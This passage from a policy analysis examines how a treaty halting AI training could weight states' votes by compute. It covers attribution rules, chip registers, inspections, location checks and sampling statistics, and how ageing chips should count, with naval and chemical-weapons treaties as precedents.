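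A treaty that credits data centres by location might credit those under foreign law, such as those in Saudi Arabia's draft, to the country whose law applies. Their owners could then choose which country gets the credit, much as shipowners choose where to register their ships.

### Which attribution rules the opinion supports

The opinion doesn't bind anyone negotiating over compute. It interprets three words in a 1948 convention, and negotiators could define those words however they liked in a new treaty. Its reasoning is still useful, because the judges gave weight to both certainty and legal authority over the ships.

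Location is certain and reflects practical authority, since the host has jurisdiction over the building. Place of incorporation is just as certain, but a state where a company has only a registered address may have little practical authority over its data centres. An ultimate-parent test gives more weight to who is really in charge, but it requires the investigations that the Court wanted to avoid. Dividing chips among their beneficial owners has the least support, because Norway's last correction required the same kind of division.

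The opinion gives an origin rule only slight support. A chip's designer is easier to identify than its owner, but the judges wanted the cooperation of states with jurisdiction over ships in service. Nobody in the dispute seems to have suggested crediting ships to the countries that built them.

The Court's reasoning doesn't support the user rule either, because applying the rule would mean going through tenants' contracts, the kind of inquiry the Court thought impractical. But India's remark about cargo is a weak argument against the rule, because a tenant chooses what the chips compute, whereas a cargo's owner doesn't steer the ship.

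A register can provide certainty and still take account of real ownership. Norway's ordinary register tests ownership before it accepts a ship, so anyone who later counts the ships on it can rely on the list. A compute treaty could do the same by letting a state register offshore chips as its own only if the owner had its head office and most of its directors in that state. Inspectors would check this when the chips were installed and again if the company changed hands, instead of reopening every case before a vote. All states would have to follow the same rules, because the 1959 dispute arose when countries with strict registers had to share a list with countries whose registers were open.

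A treaty could also base each state's dues on the same count that gives it votes, as the shipping organisation did with registered tonnage. A state that claimed another country's chips would then have to pay dues on them. That might discourage doubtful claims, but it would not deter a rich state that cared more about ending the halt than about the money.

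## Checking what states declare

Voting weights based on compute reward a state for overstating its declared holdings, meaning the compute it reports as its own under an agreement. Basing its dues on the same count would give it a reason not to. Limits have the opposite effect from voting weights, because under limits like those in the European agreement on tanks, a state gains by leaving weapons off its list. Using one declaration for votes, limits and dues would discourage states from lying in either direction, though inspectors would still have to check the numbers.

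### One declaration for several purposes

In the invented ledger, splitting offshore compute equally between host and owner gives the United States 67.75% of the votes. If China overstated its holdings by only 11%, declaring 17 units it didn't have, the total would rise from 1,000 units to 1,017 and the American share would fall to 66.6%, just below two-thirds. But if the treaty also capped each state's compute and charged dues on it, those 17 units would count toward China's cap and increase its dues.

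These pressures don't cancel out exactly. With 755 units under an ownership rule, the United States could leave 265 off its declaration and still have two-thirds of the votes (490 of 735), so it would have little reason to declare everything for fear of losing votes. A state planning a secret training run would probably accept a smaller vote to keep the run hidden. And a ceiling only discourages a state from exaggerating if the state is close to it.

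Hidden chips are a serious danger to the halt but matter less for the vote, because they don't earn anyone votes. Inspectors certifying the voting weights mainly need to see the chips a state declares, which the state has good reason to show them. Enforcing the halt also requires them to look for undeclared chips, which is much harder. Inspectors might therefore be able to check the voting weights well before they could rule out secret training.

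### What goes into a declaration

A useful declaration would list the type and number of chips at each site, their serial numbers and the company that owns them. Inspectors need the type to convert the number of chips into H100e. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't require the owner's name, so a treaty that counted compute by owner would have to add that requirement.

For offshore compute, the host government and the owners' government could both declare the same chips. The Gulf state would report that American companies owned 80 of its 100 units, and the United States would report 80 units in the Gulf. If the numbers differed, inspectors would know where to look first. Matching numbers would not prove that the declarations were accurate, since two friendly governments could agree to report the same false number.

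### Comparing declarations with makers' records

The quickest test is to compare the total number of chips states declare with the chip designers' production records. If the designers recorded 1,000 chips and states declare 1,040, at least 40 of the declared chips either don't exist or appear on two states' lists. Inspectors could check the designers' figures against the records of factories such as TSMC's.

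Sales records are less useful for finding out where chips are now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell or through distributors and many small resellers. An auditor can choose chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, but they rate this method's effectiveness as low. They think it is practical mainly for direct sales by American companies, because tracing every resale would require access to company records in many countries. Their paper is about American export controls, though they say the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

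Bloomberg reported that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips recently turned up in a Shanghai data centre. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. A count based on first sales or import records would have credited those servers to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips.

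### A register that follows each chip

A register would track chips after their first sale. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would have to report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. The register would be only as accurate as those reports.

No international register of this kind is known to exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose one for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but note that it would need foreign governments' help to cover re-exports. BIS already requires data centres with a special export authorisation to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other buyers, it has records of total shipments over time but not of what is on site today.

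Even without sales, the register would need constant updating. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If the world's 17.1 million H100e were all H100s and needed replacing at the same rate, there would be about 77,000 replacements a year. A database could easily handle that many, as long as owners reported them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. New chips could enter the register at the factory. Existing chips would be harder to add, but Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps verify many of them retroactively.

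This problem would shrink quickly for votes as new chips outnumbered the old ones, but not for the halt. As Scher and colleagues argue, the danger there depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

### Inspecting a site

Before an inspection, the company sends its inventory, the serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then choose serial numbers at random, ask to see those chips and compare them with the register. They also have to confirm that the machines work. Prosecutors in a 2026 American smuggling case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking both the equipment and the credentials of the people showing it. A stronger but slower test uses the cryptographic key built into a chip to identify it while it is running.

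An inspection can show that a chip exists and where it is, but inspectors would also need purchase contracts and company filings to determine who owns it.

Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as an established method and rate its effectiveness as high, but it is expensive and intrusive. Live video inspection costs less, and they rate its effectiveness as medium. Another idea is to ask owners to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrived in time would almost certainly have been in the country when the request was made. For export controls, owners would send the chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, while a treaty would need an international office. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet.

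Inspecting declared sites can't prove that a state has declared everything. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency in its early years relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a broad range of information about each state.

### How many serial numbers to check

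Inspectors can't look at millions of chips, but they don't need to. Suppose a share f of the entries in a declaration is false, and inspectors check n entries at random. Each entry is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the probability that all n are genuine is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table gives the chance for other cases:

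| Share of entries that is false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 300 entries works about as well for a declaration listing a million chips as for one listing 10,000, so the states with the most chips wouldn't need much larger samples.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognised only half, the 95% chance in the example would fall to about 78%. The formula also assumes that they draw their sample from the whole list. If all the false entries are at one of a state's 20 sites, inspectors who visit five sites at random have only a 25% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check at each.

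Finding a false entry is easier than working out how many votes to take away. Under the equal split, the United States would fall below two-thirds of the votes if about 5% of its 677.5 units did not exist. If inspectors checked 300 entries and found 12 false ones, they would estimate 4%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%. They would have to check more chips to determine whether the United States could lift the halt alone. They should also check faster chips at a higher rate, because a false entry for a faster chip adds more votes.

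### Satellite images and electricity

Satellite images can show where large data centres are, and Epoch AI already uses them to locate sites. Images of the buildings and cooling equipment also help researchers estimate a site's power capacity, which limits how many chips it can run.

A site's power supply sets only a rough limit on its compute unless inspectors know the chip type. The original Colossus had about 67,000 H100e for every 100 megawatts, while Stargate UAE's planned cluster would have about 202,000, so one site could have three times as much compute as another with the same power. Still, if a state declared 300,000 H100e at a 100-megawatt site today, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

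Power meters would be more informative than images. Baker and colleagues suggest placing sensors outside the chips to record the chips' power use, which could help inspectors tell whether declared machines are running. No treaty body operates such sensors for AI, and the host state would have to let inspectors install them. Neither images nor power data can identify a chip's owner.

### Location checks on the chip itself

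A chip's location can also be estimated from how quickly it answers a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, contacts the chip, which proves its identity with its built-in key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the landmark, since the signal had to travel there and back. Using several landmarks narrows the area.

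The estimate is less precise in practice because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) located computers over the internet to within 100 kilometres across a large part of the area it covered, but it didn't test AI chips. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy for chips at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip could make the estimate much more precise.

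An error of 20 miles wouldn't affect anyone's votes for a chip in Iowa. But Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is less than 20 miles from central Singapore, so the check might not identify which of the two countries a chip is in. The check also works only after a company has installed the chip and connected it to a network.

Researchers have built a basic prototype of the method for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald report an estimated cost of less than $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks. They rate the method's effectiveness as high and think companies could introduce it within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

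The check depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but verifying a treaty would require telling millions of chips apart.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool works with three generations of chips and can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from the newer two.

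On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It didn't give a start date or explain how auditors would establish the chips' location. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if each were worth 2.5 H100e, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's AI compute. China would also probably not accept a treaty's vote count if it were based on reports to an American company's servers.

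The US Congress has been considering a legal requirement since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

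The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor inventories. The department could choose site audits instead of checks on the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill's March version calls for "periodic" audits, when they need to be random or at very short notice. It also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about notice is sound, because a random sample is much less useful if the company knows the audit date well in advance.

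In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, so Foster's account is the only evidence.

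Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has passed the Senate and would pay whistleblowers who report illegal exports 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A similar reward could help a treaty body learn about false declarations, especially false claims of ownership that inspecting the machines would not reveal.

Both bills are about exports, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A treaty would need the same checks on chips in Iowa as in Malaysia, and neither bill provides for that.

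### The draft agreement's checks

In Scher and colleagues' draft, states would carry out verification by locating existing chips, tracking newly made ones, and monitoring how the chips are used. To find existing chips, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data and information from whistleblowers. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues don't think remote methods are reliable enough yet.

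Article V of the draft bars states from keeping any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of compute outside monitored facilities. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place or linked by a fast network, so dividing them between two buildings doesn't necessarily exempt them. A group just under the limit would have about one-millionth of the world's compute, so a voting count could leave out such groups unless there were a great many of them.

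The United States and China would also continue their own monitoring, including by satellite. Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they don't want either to depend entirely on the coalition's inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Inspectors could then count chips there without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

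Almost all of this is meant to catch states that declare too little. That suits the draft, because declaring more chips doesn't give a state more votes. If states added compute-weighted voting, they would also have to check that every declared chip existed and that its entry was correct. The inspectors in monitored facilities could do much of this checking.

### Private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

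The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that governments can accept international inspections of private industry. Each member must declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, whether the plants are on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control. Many of these plants belong to private companies, and members have to pass laws that make the companies cooperate. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of the sites to check the declarations.

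For lower-risk plants, the organisation chooses sites partly at random and gives 120 hours' notice. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A compute treaty would probably need a higher limit for the United States, because it would have most of the chips.

The rules for industrial plants follow location and legal control, not the nationality of shareholders. For chemical weapons, a member must declare any that it owns or possesses and any in places under its jurisdiction or control, so two members might have to declare the same weapon. As with the tanks, this double counting wouldn't work for votes.

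A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, even at an undeclared site. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues based the challenge inspections in their draft agreement on this procedure, but the draft's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block any challenge inspection, including inspections of its own data centres.

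No member of the convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Routine visits to declared plants are a more reliable precedent, but those declarations don't affect votes, and the organisation has little experience with states that want to exaggerate what they have.

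### Which attribution rule is easiest to check

All the rules require proof that the chips exist, but they differ in what else inspectors have to find out:

| Attribution rule | What else inspectors must find out | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the chip is | Site inspections and location checks |
| Nationality of the owner | Who owns the chip, and that company's nationality | Contracts and company filings |
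| Nationality of the designer | Who designed the chip | Serial numbers and makers' records |
| Nationality of the user | Who chooses the program | Rental contracts and usage records |
| Split between host and owner | Where the chip is and who owns it | Site inspections, contracts and company filings |

A chip's designer is the easiest to identify, but the designer's state would still need other governments to report which of the designer's chips had been scrapped. It would have no reason to press them for these reports, since it would lose votes with each one.

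The location rule is probably the easiest to verify overall. Inspectors can confirm that a chip exists and where it is on the same visit, and the host state has a reason to admit inspectors because it wants the votes. If it refused, the treaty could exclude its chips when allocating votes.

Declarations would be harder to check under an ownership rule. The United States would want credit for its companies' chips in the Gulf but might need the host state's permission to have them inspected. Inspectors would also have to trace companies through layers of subsidiaries, and Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify the operator of about half the foreign projects they found. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced checks on customers' identities as established but only moderately effective. Still, hyperscalers own most of the chips, so there might be few hard cases.

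The user rule is the hardest to check because tenants can change within days, and auditors can't identify the current tenant from a serial number or a location check. They could examine how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, but Avellar and Grunewald call this method novel and rate its effectiveness as medium.

### Settling disputes before a vote

Some disagreements would remain after the inspections, and someone would have to settle them before states could vote. The draft agreement has a dispute-resolution process, but its Executive Council has the final say on policy. The United States and China could each block a Council decision, and they would also be the states most likely to challenge each other's voting weights.

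The International Court of Justice would be more independent but slow. Its shipping opinion came about 17 months after the disputed election. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the world total would increase more than fivefold in that time, and the disputed figures would be too old to use.

A faster option would be for the treaty's technical body to publish a provisional count, give states a few weeks to challenge entries, and inspect the disputed sites. A small panel, with no members from the states involved, could then rule by a fixed date. The panel would need authority to decide questions of law as well as fact, because inspectors who count the chips in a joint venture can't decide which partner owns them under the treaty.

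The treaty must also specify whether to count disputed chips if the panel doesn't finish in time. Leaving them out could let one state decide a vote because of doubts about another's chips. Suppose the treaty counts compute by location and someone challenges all 100 of the Gulf state's units. Without them, the total is 900 and the United States has 600, exactly two-thirds, so it could lift the halt alone. Counting every disputed chip would be no better, since states could gain votes by making claims too late for anyone to check.

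Using each state's last certified figure would avoid both problems. If inspectors had certified 60 of the Gulf state's units the year before, and every other state's figures were settled, the total would be 960. The United States would have 62.5% and would still need a partner. The Gulf state would temporarily lose credit for the 40 units it had added since, which would give it a reason to help the inspectors finish.

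## How ageing chips should count

Once inspectors have confirmed that a declared chip exists and works, the treaty must still specify how much that chip adds to a state's vote. Companies replace their chips every few years, and a new chip can do several times as much work as the one it replaces. No published proposal seems to address how ageing chips should count towards votes. But navies and export-control officials have had to measure equipment that was going out of date, and accountants still do.

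### Five ways to count the same chips

Suppose State A has 1,000,000 H100s that are three years old, and State B has 400,000 new chips. Each of B's chips is worth 2.3 H100e, which is Epoch AI's approximate rating for Google's TPUv7. The states' shares of the vote, as percentages, would be:

| What the treaty counts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Power, if each of B's chips draws 1.5 times as much as an H100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
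| Peak performance | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Peak performance, falling in a straight line to zero over six years | 35.2 | 64.8 |
| Only chips worth at least 2 H100e | 0 | 100 |

By peak performance, A has 1,000,000 H100e and B has 920,000 (400,000 × 2.3), for a total of 1,920,000. With the six-year reduction, A's three-year-old chips count for half as much, or 500,000 H100e out of a total of 1,420,000. If lifting a halt takes two-thirds of the votes, A can do it alone if the treaty counts chips by number, and B can if the minimum is set at 2 H100e. Neither state can do it alone under the other three methods.

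Votes change only when the treaty changes how much an old chip is worth compared with a new one. Changing the unit alone has no effect. If the treaty measured compute in B's chips instead of H100s, A would have about 435,000 units and B 400,000, and A's share would still be 52.1%.

Counting chips is simple but gives too much credit to weak ones. Amazon had about 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and may have deployed as many as a million older chips in 2024. Each older chip has around 30% of a Trainium2's speed. If there were a million of them, they would make up 42% of the combined total by number but about 18% by performance.

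A count based on power also favours old chips, because they do less work for the same electricity. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. If inspectors measured power for the whole site instead of the chips alone, the count would also reward inefficient cooling.

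### The choice of number format

A chip's peak speed depends on the length of the numbers it works with. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, because it understands that major AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers in training. Scher and colleagues' 16-bit definition gives the same result for most chips, because they work twice as fast on numbers half as long.

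Some chips don't follow this pattern, and their makers would gain or lose from the choice of format. Suppose B's chips run 16-bit work at a quarter of their 8-bit speed instead of half. On the 16-bit definition, each would be worth 1.15 H100e. B's total would fall to 460,000, and A's share would rise from 52.1% to 68.5%, enough for A to lift the halt alone. Each state would want the format that its own chips handle best. Older chips without an 8-bit mode would score zero unless the treaty included a fallback, such as comparing 16-bit speeds.

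The conversion is approximate in any format, but Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the main constraint. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a treaty about training, though it would be a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model.

### Export-control thresholds that went out of date

American export controls on computers show how quickly a measure of performance can become obsolete. In the 1990s the government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the rising thresholds. In 1992 a company needed a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 1996 the threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000, and by 2002 it was 190,000. An ordinary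 new desktop in 2004 had at least 6,000 MTOPS, about thirty times the 1992 threshold.

Buyers could also link slower machines together. In 2000, when the threshold for those countries was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from computers that needed no licence. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

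In 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance, and the United States replaced MTOPS with it in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers. Cheap microprocessors had become good at these, so MTOPS overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

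The new formula counts how many trillion operations a machine does each second on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The bureau chose these weights to roughly approximate how the two types performed on real work.

The new formula raised the ratings of vector machines relative to ordinary ones. A similar revision to a compute treaty would transfer votes between states, and those about to lose votes would presumably resist it. Governments still had to revise the new formula's thresholds. They raised them after Wassenaar meetings in 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and again after the 2015 meeting.

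A fixed minimum speed for chips that count towards votes would go out of date in the same way, and would soon exclude almost nothing. If the minimum rose with each new generation, A could lose all its votes on the day it passed the speed of the H100. A low minimum could still be useful for keeping gaming chips out of the count, but it is a bad way to deal with age.

### Reducing a chip's value each year

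A straight-line reduction keeps shifting votes between states even if nobody buys or scraps a chip. After another year, A's H100s would count as 333,000 H100e and B's chips as 767,000. B would then have 69.7% of the vote, enough to lift the halt alone. Two years after that, A would have no votes, although its chips might still be working.

Reducing every chip by the same percentage each year would avoid this drift. At 10% a year, A's chips would now count as 729,000 H100e and A would have 44.2% of the vote. A year later, both states' totals would be 10% smaller, so their shares would be the same. But the states would still have to agree on the percentage, and at 30% a year A would start with only 27.2% of the vote.

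States would also have to agree on when a chip's age begins. Nvidia introduced the H200 in 2024. If age began at the design's release, an H200 sold to China in 2026 would already have lost about a third of its credit under the six-year rule. If age began at manufacture, a newly made H200 would get full credit.

While the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about 91% of it is less than two years old, so how ageing chips count makes little difference to the total. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates for much the same reason. If a halt on training new models led companies to buy fewer chips, the stock would get older and more votes would depend on how ageing chips count.

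### How long chips last

The evidence on breakdowns is mixed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, failures of the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, extrapolates this to an annual failure rate of about 9%. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the chip must be replaced. At the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, only about 0.45% of chips needed replacing each year.

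Shilov's article also reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that heavily used chips last three years at most. Goedecke traces the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post and compares it with records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled section, over 95% of the chips survived three years. After six years, the survival rate ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the chips' position. Titan is only a rough guide because newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster.

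Companies also say they keep old chips running. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old chips in full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies want investors to believe their equipment lasts, so neither is a neutral source.

Accounting rules give another set of lifetimes. A company spreads the cost of a server over its expected useful life, so a longer life reduces the cost charged against each year's profit. Accounting Today and Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* report these changes:

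| Company | Year of change | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2022 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Oracle | 2023 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Amazon, for some servers | 2025 | 6 years | 5 years |
| Meta, for most servers | 2025 | 5 years | 5.5 years |

Amazon blamed its change on the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. It also recorded a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early. Meta made the opposite change, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 profit.

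The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is a more realistic useful life for the chips than the large technology companies assume, and estimates that these companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts at Alpine Macro replied that such fears are overstated, partly because new software can improve older chips.

A treaty shouldn't borrow these accounting lives directly. They cover servers and networking equipment in general, and companies have financial reasons to lengthen or shorten them. If the treaty followed each company's books, a company that shortened the accounting life of its chips would reduce its state's votes. Shortening the life from six years to five would cut A's share from 35.2% to 30.3%, assuming B's chips were still new.

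### Market value and the ability to train

Much of the disagreement about how long chips last is about money. A company may replace a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson estimates that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*. If a treaty reduced A's credit by the same percentage, A would have only 10–14% of the vote.

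Chips also stop training the leading models long before they stop working. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the publication of the last model known to have been trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The computer scientist David Bader estimates in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that chips are useful for training for 18 to 24 months and can then answer users' queries for about five more years.

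These figures describe what companies choose to do when they can buy something better. An old H100 still does as many operations a second as it did when new. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Meta's H100s ran at about 38% of their peak speed, so 10,000 of them working as efficiently would take:

10^24 / (10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.38) ≈ 266,000 seconds, or about three days.

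A would need only 1% of its three-year-old chips for this. A state that wanted to cheat wouldn't care much about their resale price, though it would need more chips and electricity to match a competitor with new ones.

If votes on a halt gave older chips less weight, states would have an incentive to keep buying new ones during the halt. This is a good reason to count working chips at full peak performance, whatever their age. The main argument against doing so is that states would keep nearly useless machines switched on to preserve their votes, but that seems less harmful than buying new chips. If states insist on an age discount, they should apply it only to votes and keep old chips under full inspection.

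### Battleships and replacement ages

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with ageing capital ships, the largest warships other than aircraft carriers, by limiting the total tonnage of their replacements (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

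A ship's tonnage didn't shrink as it got older. A navy could generally replace a capital ship 20 years after it was completed, and could start building the new one after 17. It had to begin disabling the old ship by the day the new one was ready, and finish scrapping it within 18 months.

Under a similar rule, A could replace its million H100s with about 435,000 of the newer chips and keep the same voting weight. Its share wouldn't fall just because time had passed, and it couldn't gain votes by modernising. During the changeover, a compute treaty would have to count either the old chips or their replacements, but not both, or states could temporarily gain votes by replacing many chips at once.

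The negotiators also had to define a ton, and they chose "standard displacement", the weight of water displaced by a ship fully equipped and manned but carrying no fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Ships already completed kept the ratings their countries had given them. A compute treaty could likewise let installed chips keep their old ratings whenever the H100e formula changed. Each change would then move fewer votes, but the ratings of old and new chips would no longer be strictly comparable.

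Even replacement ages were open to renegotiation. In 1930 the naval powers agreed not to start any replacement capital ships between 1931 and 1936, except for ships lost by accident. The 1936 treaty treated a capital ship as over-age only after 26 years, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The Washington treaty had also provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years. A review after eight years would come far too late for chips. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, and by January 2026 it accounted for less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

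### How often to recount

Suppose inspectors count chips by peak performance once a year and give A 52.1% of the vote. The next day, B installs another 400,000 of its 2.3-H100e chips. A's share of compute falls to 35.2%, the same as if its chips had lost half their performance, but A keeps 52.1% of the vote until the next count.

At the current growth rate, an annual count could miss about 70% of the world's compute by the time the next count is due, and a quarterly count could miss about 26%. Counting every quarter would cost more, but inspectors could update the numbers from makers' records and deliveries and save most site visits for an annual check. An annual count might be enough once a halt had slowed purchases.

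Recounting chips before every vote would give the most current figures, but states could then call a vote just after a large delivery. Fixed count dates would prevent that, though companies could still hurry to install chips before each date.

### Freezing the weights when a halt begins

States could avoid recounts by fixing the voting weights on the day the halt starts. Nobody could then gain votes by buying chips after that day, and the treaty wouldn't need a depreciation rule, because each state would keep its votes even if it later scrapped the chips. But states that knew the date in advance could rush to acquire chips before it.

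Choosing a date in the past would stop the race but make the count less reliable, since inspectors couldn't see data centres as they were on that date and would have to rely mostly on sales and company records. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span roughly a factor of two, and even a treaty body with better access to the records might not settle every dispute.

Late builders have the best case against a freeze. If a treaty credited compute by location and froze voting weights before Stargate UAE opened, the Emirates would get no votes for the chips there but would still have to restrict them for as long as the halt lasted.

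There is a strong argument for freezing the weights during a short halt. A freeze stops late builders from earning votes with new data centres, but it also removes an incentive to build. Without it, the United States and China could earn votes the same way, and they could probably build more. The argument gets weaker each year, because the frozen weights reflect less and less of the compute that states are being asked to control.

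In the Washington treaty, the naval powers accepted fixed limits, but only for certain ships and for a limited time. The treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936. France declared on ratifying it that the ratios didn't express the countries' relative maritime interests and couldn't be extended to other types of ship. States might accept frozen voting weights more easily if the weights also expired on a set date and applied only to the vote on lifting the halt.

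A compromise would be to average each state's frozen share of compute with its current share. Suppose State C has no chips when the halt begins, then builds 480,000 H100e while A and B add nothing, so that C has 20% of the compute. C would get no votes under a frozen count and 20% under a full recount. Averaging the two would give C 10% of the votes, A 46.9% and B 43.1%.
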